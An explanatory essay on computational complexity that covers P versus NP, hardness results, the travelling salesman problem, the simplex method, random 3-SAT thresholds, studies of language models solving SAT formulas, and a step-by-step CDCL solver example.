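# Hard and easy problems in computational complexity, and what the boundary between them means for AI

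## What complexity theory means by hard and easy

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and how fast that need grows as the inputs get larger. It grew out of the theory of computability, which Alan Turing and others founded in the 1930s to find out what a machine can compute at all. Scott Aaronson writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that once computers became common in the 1960s, almost every problem people cared about turned out to be computable, so the pressing question became which ones a machine could solve in a feasible amount of time.

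Complexity theory classifies many useful problems as hard, including routing, scheduling and the search for proofs, yet programs routinely solve large examples of them. This is possible because "hard" has a technical meaning that is narrower than the everyday one. People who argue about the limits of AI often cite the technical results but use "hard" in its everyday sense.

### Problems, instances and running time

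In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, and an instance is one particular input. For example, multiplying two whole numbers is a problem, and 17 times 23 is an instance of it. An algorithm solves the problem only if it gives the right answer on every instance.

Theorists express running time as a function of n, the size of the input, and usually count the steps on the slowest input of each size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, n² steps take ten microseconds and 2ⁿ steps take about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware helps little with the switches, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more of them in the same time.

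An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. Aaronson acknowledges that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far quicker in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though only the second counts as efficient. He argues that such cases are rare and that the dividing line stays the same under almost any change in the details of the machine. The convention also has the advantage that a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time.

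### P, NP and a small formula

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a program can check all 44,850 pairs in an instant, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find the names than trying every group of 300. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

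The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT: given a list of clauses, decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In 3-SAT each clause has three variables or negated variables. Here is a small instance:

- A: x or y or z
- B: not x or not y or z
- C: not x or y or not z
- D: x or not y or not z

Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible settings. Clause A, for instance, fails only when all three variables are false. We can solve the instance by hand by first setting x to true. This satisfies clauses A and D, and reduces B to "not y or z" and C to "y or not z". Both hold when y and z have the same value, so x true, y false, z false is a solution. Trying all eight settings would have worked just as well, but with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings to try.

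The two shrunken clauses form an instance of 2-SAT, the version with two variables per clause, which is in P. If one option in a two-variable clause fails, the other must hold. For example, "not y or z" means that if y is true then z must be true, and if z is false then y must be false. An algorithm can represent each of these implications as an arrow. The formula has no solution exactly when, for some variable, the arrows lead from "true" to "false" and also back from "false" to "true". Checking for this takes time proportional to the length of the formula. In a three-variable clause, ruling out one option still leaves a choice between two others, so an algorithm may have to guess and try each possibility in turn, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the three-variable version.

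A reduction is a quick translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, the formula above can be turned into a problem about friendships. Each entry in each clause becomes a person, twelve in all. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and "not x" would. A group of four mutual friends must then contain one entry from each clause, with no contradictions, and setting those entries to true solves the formula. One such group is x from A, "not y" from B, "not z" from C and x from D. The translation works for any 3-SAT formula, so a fast method for finding groups of mutual friends would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

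A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that NP-complete problems exist, and Leonid Levin showed it independently. Cook used a formula to describe, step by step, the run of any program that checks evidence. The formula has a solution exactly when some evidence makes the program output yes. In 1972, Richard Karp used reductions to show that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete, and the list has since grown to tens of thousands. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

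### What a claim of hardness rests on

Some problems can be proved hard without relying on any unproven assumption. The basic tool is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It says that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. The proof considers all programs that stop within n² steps and constructs a new program that takes the text of any of them, runs that program on its own text, and gives the opposite answer. The new program differs from each of the original programs on at least one input, so none of them solves the same problem, yet it needs only somewhat more than n² steps. This method is called diagonalization.

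In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used the theorem to show that any method for deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of play, takes exponential time. Their result depends on considering boards of every size. Ordinary chess has one board size and finitely many positions, so the result doesn't limit how well a program can play it.

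Other proofs also need no unproven assumptions but cover only one kind of algorithm. One example is Anthropic's proof, released on 23 November 2026, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in the 1970s. It concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but computing permanents is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that any scheme for computing the n × n permanent using only additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant c above 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best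 known method.

But ordinary programs can also look at individual digits and branch on what they find, as well as add and multiply. Fortnow points out that algebraic schemes may therefore be much weaker than general computation. One reason he gives for suspecting this is that a randomised algorithm can quickly test whether an algebraic scheme computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding test for logical circuits is NP-complete. The new theorem therefore leaves P versus NP open.

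Most hardness claims are weaker still, because they are conditional. Proving a problem NP-hard shows that it has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. "Provably hard" nearly always means this, with the condition left unstated. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow explained that researchers rely on assumptions because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright. Besides P ≠ NP, he named several assumptions that he called "quite strong". He said that one could not be completely confident in them, though he thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. Two of them have since been settled. The strong exponential-time hypothesis was disproved in October 2026, along with the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Unique Games Conjecture, about how well one can approximate certain problems, was proved by an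 OpenAI model in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

As of early December 2026, P ≠ NP had been neither proved nor refuted. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it a point after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He thought a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon but declined to guess when. Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity on 3 December, also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and nobody understands computation well enough to do that. One of his readers replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, which makes "not in my lifetime" a bold forecast. That objection seems fair, given the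 year's events.

The P versus NP question also matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Fortnow notes that an algorithm proving P = NP could be too slow for anyone to use, and that if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks can still do well on the problems people have.

### Worst cases, average cases and one-way functions

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but this doesn't tell us how common those formulas are. Sorting shows how worst-case and typical performance can differ. Quicksort takes about n² steps on its worst inputs, while merge sort never takes more than about n log n. Even so, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what complexity implies for machine intelligence, notes that quicksort is usually faster.

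Average-case hardness is a stronger property, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A problem may be hard on average under one distribution and easy under another. Nobody has derived average-case hardness for an NP problem from P ≠ NP alone.

Cryptography needs still more, because a code is useless if it protects only a few unusual messages, and whoever creates a hard problem must also know its solution. A one-way function captures both requirements. It is a function f that is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). "Negligible" means that, as the input length n grows, the chance eventually drops below 1/n^k for every fixed k. Multiplying two large random primes is the classic candidate. Aaronson gives the running time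 of the best known method for factoring an n-digit number as roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n, compared with n² or less for multiplying, and most of the cryptography on the Internet depends on that gap.

No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they do, then P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose P = NP and we want to find an input x that produces a given output of an easily computed function. Whether some such x begins with 0 is an NP question, so a fast algorithm can answer it. Repeating this for each later digit recovers all of x, so the function is not one-way. No one knows whether the converse holds. Even if P ≠ NP, hard instances might be too rare, or too difficult to generate along with their answers, for cryptography to work.

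### Ways round a hardness result

An NP-hardness theorem is about finding exact answers on every instance as instance sizes grow without limit. People solving practical problems can usually give up at least one of these requirements.

A problem that is hard in general may still be manageable in practice. The instances may have special structure. A sorting method that works only by comparing pairs needs about n log n steps, but if the items are whole numbers in a modest range, one can sort them in time proportional to n. The formulas that engineers give to SAT solvers are also far from arbitrary. In other cases, the instances may be typical ones from a distribution where bad cases are rare, or small enough for a slow method to finish. Sometimes one can change the question. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions warehouse robots, which navigate poorly in general but manage well once someone puts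 barcodes on the floor.

Complexity theory also sets limits on approximate answers. The Vertex Cover problem is to pick as few points of a network as possible so that every link has at least one end among them. A simple method takes any link not yet covered, picks both its ends, and repeats until every link is covered. It never picks more than twice the minimum number of points. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, a September 2026 proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, the simple method's guarantee is therefore about as good as any efficient method can offer, though much better results may be possible on particular networks.

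### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard. If the distances can be arbitrary, even approximating the shortest tour within a fixed factor is NP-hard, because one wrong link can be long enough to push the tour past that factor. When the distance between two cities is the same in both directions and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, a method known for decades guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the optimum. Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* also gives this figure.

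Actual performance is much better than the guarantee. The largest well-known example is a map of 1,904,711 populated places around the world. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* records the best tour so far as 7,515,755,912 metres long, found by Yuichi Nagata on 17 October 2025. A 2007 computation showed that no tour can be shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres. Nagata's tour is therefore at most 0.0471%, or about 3,500 kilometres, longer than the shortest possible tour.

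Exact solutions are available for smaller maps, some of them quite large. The record rose from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points in 2005–06, when a team used a program called Concorde to solve a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) published the certification of that result in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, last updated in August 2022, still listed it as the largest instance anyone had solved. A 2025 computation came close, finding the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea.

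In the Korean case, proving that a tour was optimal took far longer than finding it. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun, who writes tour-finding software, had a good tour within an hour of receiving the data and a better one the next day. The second tour was optimal, but proving this took until the following year and used about 44 years of processor time. For the proof, Concorde relaxes the problem by allowing a tour to use fractions of links, subject to rules that every real tour obeys. For instance, the links that lead out of any group of cities must add up to at least two. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and no real tour can be shorter than its best value. Adding more rules raises this lower bound. When the program runs out of useful rules, it splits the problem in two, according to whether the tour uses a particular link, and continues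 on each half.

For the Korean bars, this splitting produced 2,121 subproblems. An earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs had far fewer stops but needed 557,271 subproblems and about 250 processor-years. The difference is partly due to a change of method, since the team spent more effort on each split for the Korean tour. The team acknowledges that luck may also have contributed, and that computations this long cannot be repeated often enough to tell.

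In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) deliberately constructed maps that are hard to solve. On these maps, the basic model needs exponentially many of the rules about groups of cities, the same rules that Concorde uses, before it returns a proper tour. Some of the maps lie in the ordinary plane. In experiments, Concorde's running time on them grew exponentially. The proof of hardness covers one model and the experiments tested one program, but the proof needs no assumption about P and NP.

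### The simplex method

The gap between the TSP's worst-case difficulty and practical experience is still mostly unexplained, but theorists have made good progress in explaining a similar gap for one famous algorithm.

Linear programming is the problem of maximising a weighted sum of d variables subject to n linear inequalities, such as limits on the materials and hours available to a factory. The inequalities define a many-sided solid. If an optimum exists and the solid has corners, at least one corner is optimal. The simplex method, in use since 1948, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no move improves the result, using a pivot rule to choose each edge. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that the number of moves in practice grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem. However, for almost every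 major pivot rule, researchers have built examples that require exponentially many moves.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built the first problem known to make the simplex method take exponentially many steps. In a two-variable version, x lies between 0 and 1, y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4, and the goal is to maximise y. The corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the method could go straight up to the best corner, (0, 1). But moving x also improves y a little, so a rule that picks the first variable that helps will go through all four corners. Adding a third variable z, bounded by y in the same way that y is bounded by x, and maximising z instead makes the walk visit all eight corners of a distorted cube. Each new variable doubles the number of corners visited. With 50 variables and only 100 inequalities, the walk has about 10¹⁵ steps.

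Theorists first tried to explain why this does not happen in practice by averaging over random linear programs. In the 1970s and 1980s this gave polynomial bounds, but random programs look nothing like real ones. In 2001, Spielman and Teng proposed a compromise in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. An adversary picks a linear program, and then a little random noise is added to every number in it. The smoothed running time is the largest expected time the adversary can force. This approaches worst-case analysis as the noise shrinks and average-case analysis as it grows. They proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in n, d and 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. On this view, the bad examples depend on a precise arrangement of numbers that small random changes destroy.

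The first bound was huge, with factors of n^86 and d^55. Later papers reduced it, and Bach and Huiberts reached about σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) moves. They also proved that no simplex method can improve on the σ^(−1/2) by more than logarithmic factors. Making the noise a hundred times smaller multiplies their bound by only ten.

Huiberts, who contributed to this theory, doubts that it is the right explanation. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black, Huiberts and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most real linear programs fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, whereas the theory's noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise is added only to the non-zero entries, a standard pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's example. The theory also predicts that noisier data should help, but software manuals advise users to enter their numbers as precisely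 as they can. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* instead models the software as well as the data. Commercial programs tolerate tiny violations of the inequalities, rescale the input and deliberately shift the limits by small random amounts. The paper proves a polynomial bound for a model that includes these features.

In November 2026, OpenAI refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a polynomial in n and d bounds the number of edges one must cross between any two corners of a solid. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) discusses the result and is by Kalai, who led a public collaboration on the question in 2010. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts explains that a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot run in polynomial time in the worst case, whatever its pivot rule, because on some solids even the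 shortest path is too long. She expects little practical effect, since the smallest such solid from the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real programs do not stick to exact corners.

Linear programming is an easy problem, known to be in P since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979, which does not walk along edges. The textbook simplex method for solving it can still take exponential time in the worst case, and this is proven without assuming that P ≠ NP.

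## Random 3-SAT: where the hard instances lie

Random linear programs turned out to be a poor guide to real ones. Random SAT formulas are just as unlike the formulas engineers write, but researchers have learned more about hardness from them, because a typical formula's difficulty can largely be predicted from one number, the ratio of clauses to variables.

To generate a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, one picks three different variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. As m/n grows, the share of formulas that have a solution falls from nearly all to nearly none. With many variables, the drop is abrupt and comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Search programs also take longest on formulas near that ratio.

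### The peak in solving time

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor drew attention to this pattern in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991). They knew that typical instances of NP-complete problems are often easy and wanted to find the hard ones. They generated random instances of several such problems, varied one parameter, and counted the steps a backtracking program needed. Such a program makes one choice at a time, works out what follows, and goes back to an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction.

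Their samples were small. For Hamilton circuits (round trips through a network that visit every point once), they used 20 random networks at each setting. They used about five to estimate how often a network can be coloured so that linked points have different colours, and they left out the middle of the transition because those instances took too long. For each of these problems, and for K-SAT, the computation needed to solve an instance peaked at about the point where the chance of a solution dropped to nearly zero.

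Their explanation still holds up well. With few constraints there are many solutions, and the program finds one quickly. With many constraints, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the program can quickly rule out whole families of settings. In between, many very different settings violate only a few constraints, and the program may set almost all the variables before it reaches a contradiction caused by an early choice.

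Cheeseman and colleagues could produce hard SAT formulas only by translating hard colouring problems. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), Mitchell, Selman and Levesque showed how to generate them directly. They ran a backtracking program on random 3-SAT formulas of up to 50 variables and found that the effort rose to a peak at about 4.3 clauses per variable, then fell. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Chen and Chen ran MiniSat, a newer solver that uses CDCL, on formulas with 75 variables and found the same peak in the median number of choices.

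Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions away from the peak where the median difficulty is low but occasional random formulas are extraordinarily hard. The difficulty of formulas from industry is largely unrelated to the ratio, as Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*.

Problems in P can also have a transition of this kind. Every 2-SAT instance is easy, yet random 2-SAT formulas change abruptly from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at one clause per variable, however many variables there are, as Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed proved in 1992. This disproves a conjecture by Cheeseman and colleagues that such a transition separates NP-complete problems from those in P. They thought that a problem in P would have no transition, or would have one only at some small fixed size.

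### Counting the solutions

A short calculation, which mathematicians call the first-moment method, gives a rough idea of where the 3-SAT transition must be. Fix any setting of the n variables. A random clause rules out one of the eight possible settings of its three variables, so our setting satisfies it with probability 7/8. It satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2ⁿ settings, so the expected number of solutions is

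2ⁿ × (7/8)^m.

The probability that a formula has at least one solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions. So if the expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows, almost all formulas are unsatisfiable. This happens when m/n is above log 2 / log(8/7), or about 5.19.

The transition comes much earlier. At a ratio of 4.267 with n = 200, about half of all formulas have no solution, but the expected number of solutions is still about 5 × 10¹⁰. Even at a ratio of 5, where almost every formula of this size is unsatisfiable, the expected number is about 160. A few formulas with very many solutions account for most of these expected values.

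To see why solutions come in bunches, we can fix one setting of 200 variables and draw 853 random clauses that it satisfies, a ratio of about 4.267 clauses per variable. Each clause has seven possible patterns of true and false entries, and three of these have exactly one true entry, so about 366 of the clauses depend on a single variable. These clauses are spread at random over the variables, leaving about 32 variables that no clause depends on alone. Flipping any one of the 32 gives another solution. A formula with one solution is therefore likely to have a great many, and the average counts all of them.

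### Clusters of solutions

One way to avoid this overcounting is to count clusters of solutions instead of single solutions. Physicists developed the tools for this while studying spin glasses, disordered magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. A formula's variables correspond to the directions of the atoms, and the number of violated clauses corresponds to the energy, so a solution is a state with zero energy. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews this connection.

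In the physicists' account, most solutions at low ratios are connected, so one can move between them by changing a few variables at a time without violating any clause. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) describes how the solutions break up into exponentially many separate clusters as the ratio rises, and how the largest clusters hold most of the solutions at still higher ratios. Physicists calculate that the break-up happens at a ratio of roughly 3.9 for 3-SAT. Moving between clusters then requires changing a sizeable share of the variables at once.

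Near the threshold, clusters also contain frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution in the cluster. These cause trouble for a program that sets variables one by one, because it may make two choices that each fit some cluster but that no single cluster allows together. The conflict may not appear until much later.

Adding clauses destroys clusters. Stephan Mertens, Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina estimated how the number of clusters grows with n at each ratio, and placed the threshold at about 4.267, where the growth rate drops to zero. Their calculation counts each cluster once, whatever its size, so a few huge clusters cannot distort it as they distort the first-moment average.

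### Proving that the threshold exists

The physicists' method has no general mathematical justification, and proving that there is a fixed threshold at all took more than thirty years. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the transition becomes sharp as n grows, but he could not rule out that its location keeps shifting with n. Ding, Sly and Sun's *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014) ruled this out for k-SAT, the version with k variables per clause, when k is large enough, and proved that the threshold is exactly where the physicists predicted. The proof does not cover k = 3.

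Carenini (2026) settled the remaining cases by proving a bound on the width of the transition strong enough to show that the threshold exists for every k from 3 up. The best explicit bound on this width had not improved for more than 25 years. OpenAI produced a different proof shortly afterwards, which Gamarnik (2026) rewrote for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

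The OpenAI proof follows a formula as random clauses are added one at a time until no solution is left. In this proof, a variable is frozen only if it has the same value in every solution of the whole formula, which is a stricter definition than the physicists use. For 3-SAT, a new clause removes all remaining solutions exactly when its three variables are all frozen at values that violate the clause. If f of the n variables are frozen, the probability of this is (f/2n)³.

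The proof then shows that, averaged over the process, the expected number of frozen variables is at most about n^(1/3). This limits how much any one clause can affect whether the formula is satisfiable. It follows that the number of clauses at which the last solution disappears varies by at most about n^(5/6), a share of n that shrinks to zero as n grows.

It remains to show that the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas typically become unsatisfiable approaches a fixed limit as the number of variables, n, grows. Apart from small corrections, the typical number of clauses at which a formula with a + b variables becomes unsatisfiable is at least the sum of the typical numbers for a variables and for b variables. A sequence with this property converges when divided by n, so the ratio has a limit.

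This proves that a threshold exists for 3-SAT but doesn't give its value. Earlier work lowered the upper bound from 5.19 to 4.4898. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, used a computer-checked proof to lower it to 4.268, just above the physicists' prediction of 4.267. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) shows that the predicted value is itself an upper bound.

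Lower bounds on the threshold have improved more slowly. According to Vorobyev, analyses of solution-finding algorithms show that formulas are almost always satisfiable up to a ratio of 3.52. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, derives an exact formula for the threshold, but it is much more complicated than the physicists' calculation. Whether the two always give the same value is still open for small k, including 3. Panchenko also proves that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, every setting of the variables almost surely violates at least a fixed positive share of the clauses.

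### Survey propagation

The cluster picture also led to an algorithm called survey propagation, which Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Zecchina published in 2002. It estimates how often, across the clusters, each clause forces the value of each of its variables.

The clause "x or y or z" forces x to be true in any cluster where the rest of the formula forces y and z to be false. If the algorithm currently estimates that y is forced to be false in 60% of clusters and z in 50%, it treats these as independent and estimates that the clause forces x to be true in 30%. It repeats such updates throughout the formula until the estimates stop changing. Then it fixes the variable with the strongest tendency towards one value, simplifies the formula and starts again. Once the estimates no longer favour any value, it passes the remaining formula, which should be easy by then, to an ordinary local search.

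Survey propagation has solved random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables at ratios of about 4.2 clauses per variable. This is well above the ratio at which the solutions are thought to break up into clusters, so clustering alone does not make a formula intractable. However, the algorithm cannot show that a formula has no solution, and nobody has proved that it works up to the satisfiability threshold.

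For large k, the gap between where solutions exist and where a fast method provably finds them is much wider. As *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) explains, the search algorithm with the best guarantee, by Amin Coja-Oghlan, works up to a ratio of about 2^k (ln k)/k. This matches the ratio at which clusters and frozen variables appear. The satisfiability threshold is near 2^k ln 2. For k = 20, ignoring smaller terms, the algorithm works up to about 157,000 clauses per variable, and solutions exist up to about 727,000.

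### The overlap gap property

Theorists have used the cluster picture to prove that certain kinds of algorithm must fail. The main tool is the overlap gap property, which David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan first used against local algorithms in 2013. In its simplest form, it means that any two solutions agree either on a large share of the variables or on a much smaller share, never on an amount in between. For instance, any two solutions might agree on either more than 90% of the variables or fewer than 70%.

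The property rules out stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes only slightly when one clause changes. Suppose a stable algorithm could solve these formulas. We turn a random formula F into an unrelated random formula G by replacing one clause at a time, run the algorithm after each replacement, and compare each answer with the original answer for F. The answers agree on every variable at the start but on only about half by the end, because F and G are unrelated. Each replacement changes the agreement only slightly, so at some stage it must lie between 70% and 90%. The proofs use a stronger version of the property, which covers solutions of all the formulas along the way and rules out any pair with agreement in that range, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one formula.

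In 2021, Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used a version involving many solutions at once to prove a limit for random k-SAT. They considered algorithms whose outputs are low-degree polynomials in the input, including Coja-Oghlan's method and survey propagation run for a limited number of rounds. For large k, all such algorithms fail at ratios above roughly 4.9 times the ratio Coja-Oghlan's method reaches. The result needs no assumption about P and NP, but it covers only this class of algorithms.

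### XOR-SAT, where the solutions cluster but the problem is easy

There is a close relative of 3-SAT that shows how much depends on the class of algorithms. In 3-XOR-SAT, each clause requires the number of true variables among its three to be odd, or requires it to be even. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and add so that 1 + 1 = 0, each clause is a linear equation. Here is an instance with four variables:

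- A: x + y + z = 1
- B: x + y + w = 0
- C: x + z + w = 0

Adding A and B cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Adding A and C leaves y + w = 1. If w is 0, then y and z are both 1, and A gives x = 1. If w is 1, then y and z are both 0, and x is again 1. The instance therefore has two solutions. x is frozen, and moving from one solution to the other means changing y, z and w together.

Random 3-XORSAT instances show the same large-scale features as random 3-SAT. Solutions break up into clusters with frozen variables at a ratio of about 0.82 equations per variable and disappear at about 0.92. Between these ratios the solutions have an overlap gap, and local search programs get stuck just as they do on hard 3-SAT formulas. But Gaussian elimination, which cancels variables by adding equations, solves any instance with n variables in at most about n³ steps. If there is no solution, it produces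 the contradiction 0 = 1.

The overlap gap argument does not apply to Gaussian elimination because elimination is not stable. Changing one equation can change the answer for a large share of the variables. Elimination works because adding two valid equations gives another valid equation, and nothing similar is known for ordinary 3-SAT clauses. It also fails when the equations cannot all hold and the task is to satisfy as many as possible, which is an NP-hard problem.

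The overlap gap property also appears in an easy problem that, unlike XOR-SAT, has no hidden system of equations. In 2024, Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm showed that finding the shortest path between two points in certain random networks has this property. The shape of the solution space therefore rules out some methods, but it cannot show that no efficient method exists.

Random 3-SAT near the threshold may well be hard for every algorithm, but nobody has proved this, even assuming that P ≠ NP. Each known lower bound applies to only one kind of method. Resolution, for example, needs exponentially long proofs for random unsatisfiable formulas at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables.

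### Language models on random formulas

Researchers have also used the threshold to test language models, expecting a model that relies on superficial patterns to do worst where those patterns help least. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables. They presented some as lists of clauses and others as puzzles about choosing food that suits everyone at a table. When asked to find a solution or report that none existed, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10% accuracy near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas.

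R1's written reasoning included recognisable search methods, such as backtracking and looking for variables that appear with only one sign. Its failures were often bookkeeping errors. In one case it considered only 47 of 48 clauses, and in others it stopped before trying every branch. Such mistakes have little to do with NP-hardness, because ten variables have only 1,024 settings, which a simple program can check in a fraction of a second.

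Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas, drawing 320 with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio, so their accuracy was high below the threshold and close to zero above it. Only GPT-5's answers shifted steadily towards "unsatisfiable" as the ratio rose, though much more gradually than the actual share of unsatisfiable formulas. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found a similar bias on specially structured formulas, where Llama 3.3 70B called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable.

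Zhang and colleagues removed the benefit of such a bias by testing models on pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and giving credit only if a model classified both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero on this test, and tossing a coin scores 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but about four-fifths of its 50-variable runs timed out, so the second figure is weak evidence. It still did well with 50 variables on 2-SAT, which doesn't require a long search.

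These scores are out of date, because neither study includes any of the much stronger models released since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The models also had to work through the formulas in text. A model that can run code could use MiniSat to solve a 75-variable formula almost instantly.

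## Industrial SAT: why solvers handle millions of variables

The best solvers can fail on random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold with only a few hundred variables, at least when the formula has no solution. Yet modern solvers easily handle industrial formulas, which come from engineering problems, with tens of millions of variables and clauses, as Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*. Since the solvers are the same, the explanation must lie in the industrial formulas or in how well they suit the solvers. Researchers have looked for an explanation for more than two decades, and work from 2026 gives a partial one.

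Many of these formulas come from checking hardware designs. In bounded model checking, an engineer specifies a circuit and a bad state, such as two traffic lights showing green at once. A program writes a formula that has a solution exactly when the circuit can reach the bad state in K steps. The formula contains one copy of the circuit's clauses for each step, and a solution gives a sequence of inputs that leads to the bad state. Engineers and researchers also use SAT solvers for software analysis, planning and cryptography.

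### A CDCL run, step by step

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s. Here is a formula with seven variables to show how it works:

- A: not p or q
- B: p or q
- C: not r or s
- D: not q or not t or u
- E: not q or not t or not u
- F: t or v
- G: t or not v

The solver begins with a decision, say that p is true. Clause A now holds only if q is true, so the solver sets q to true. Filling in a value that a clause forces is called propagation. Next the solver decides that r is true, and C forces s to be true. Then it decides that t is true. D forces u to be true, but this leaves every entry in E false, which is called a conflict.

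An older backtracking program would change t and carry on. A CDCL solver first works out what caused the conflict. E failed because q, t and u are all true, and D forced u to be true once q and t were. So q and t can never both be true, and the solver records this as a new clause, H: not q or not t.

The variables r and s had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver jumps back past them to the point just after it chose p, where q is true and H forces t to be false. Now F forces v to be true and G fails. The solver learns a clause with a single entry, I: t, from F and G. This clause holds whatever the solver chose earlier, so the solver jumps back to the start and sets t to true. H then forces q to be false, A forces p to be false, and B fails. There are no decisions left to undo, so the formula has no solution. The run took three decisions and three conflicts, while trying every setting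 would have meant checking 128.

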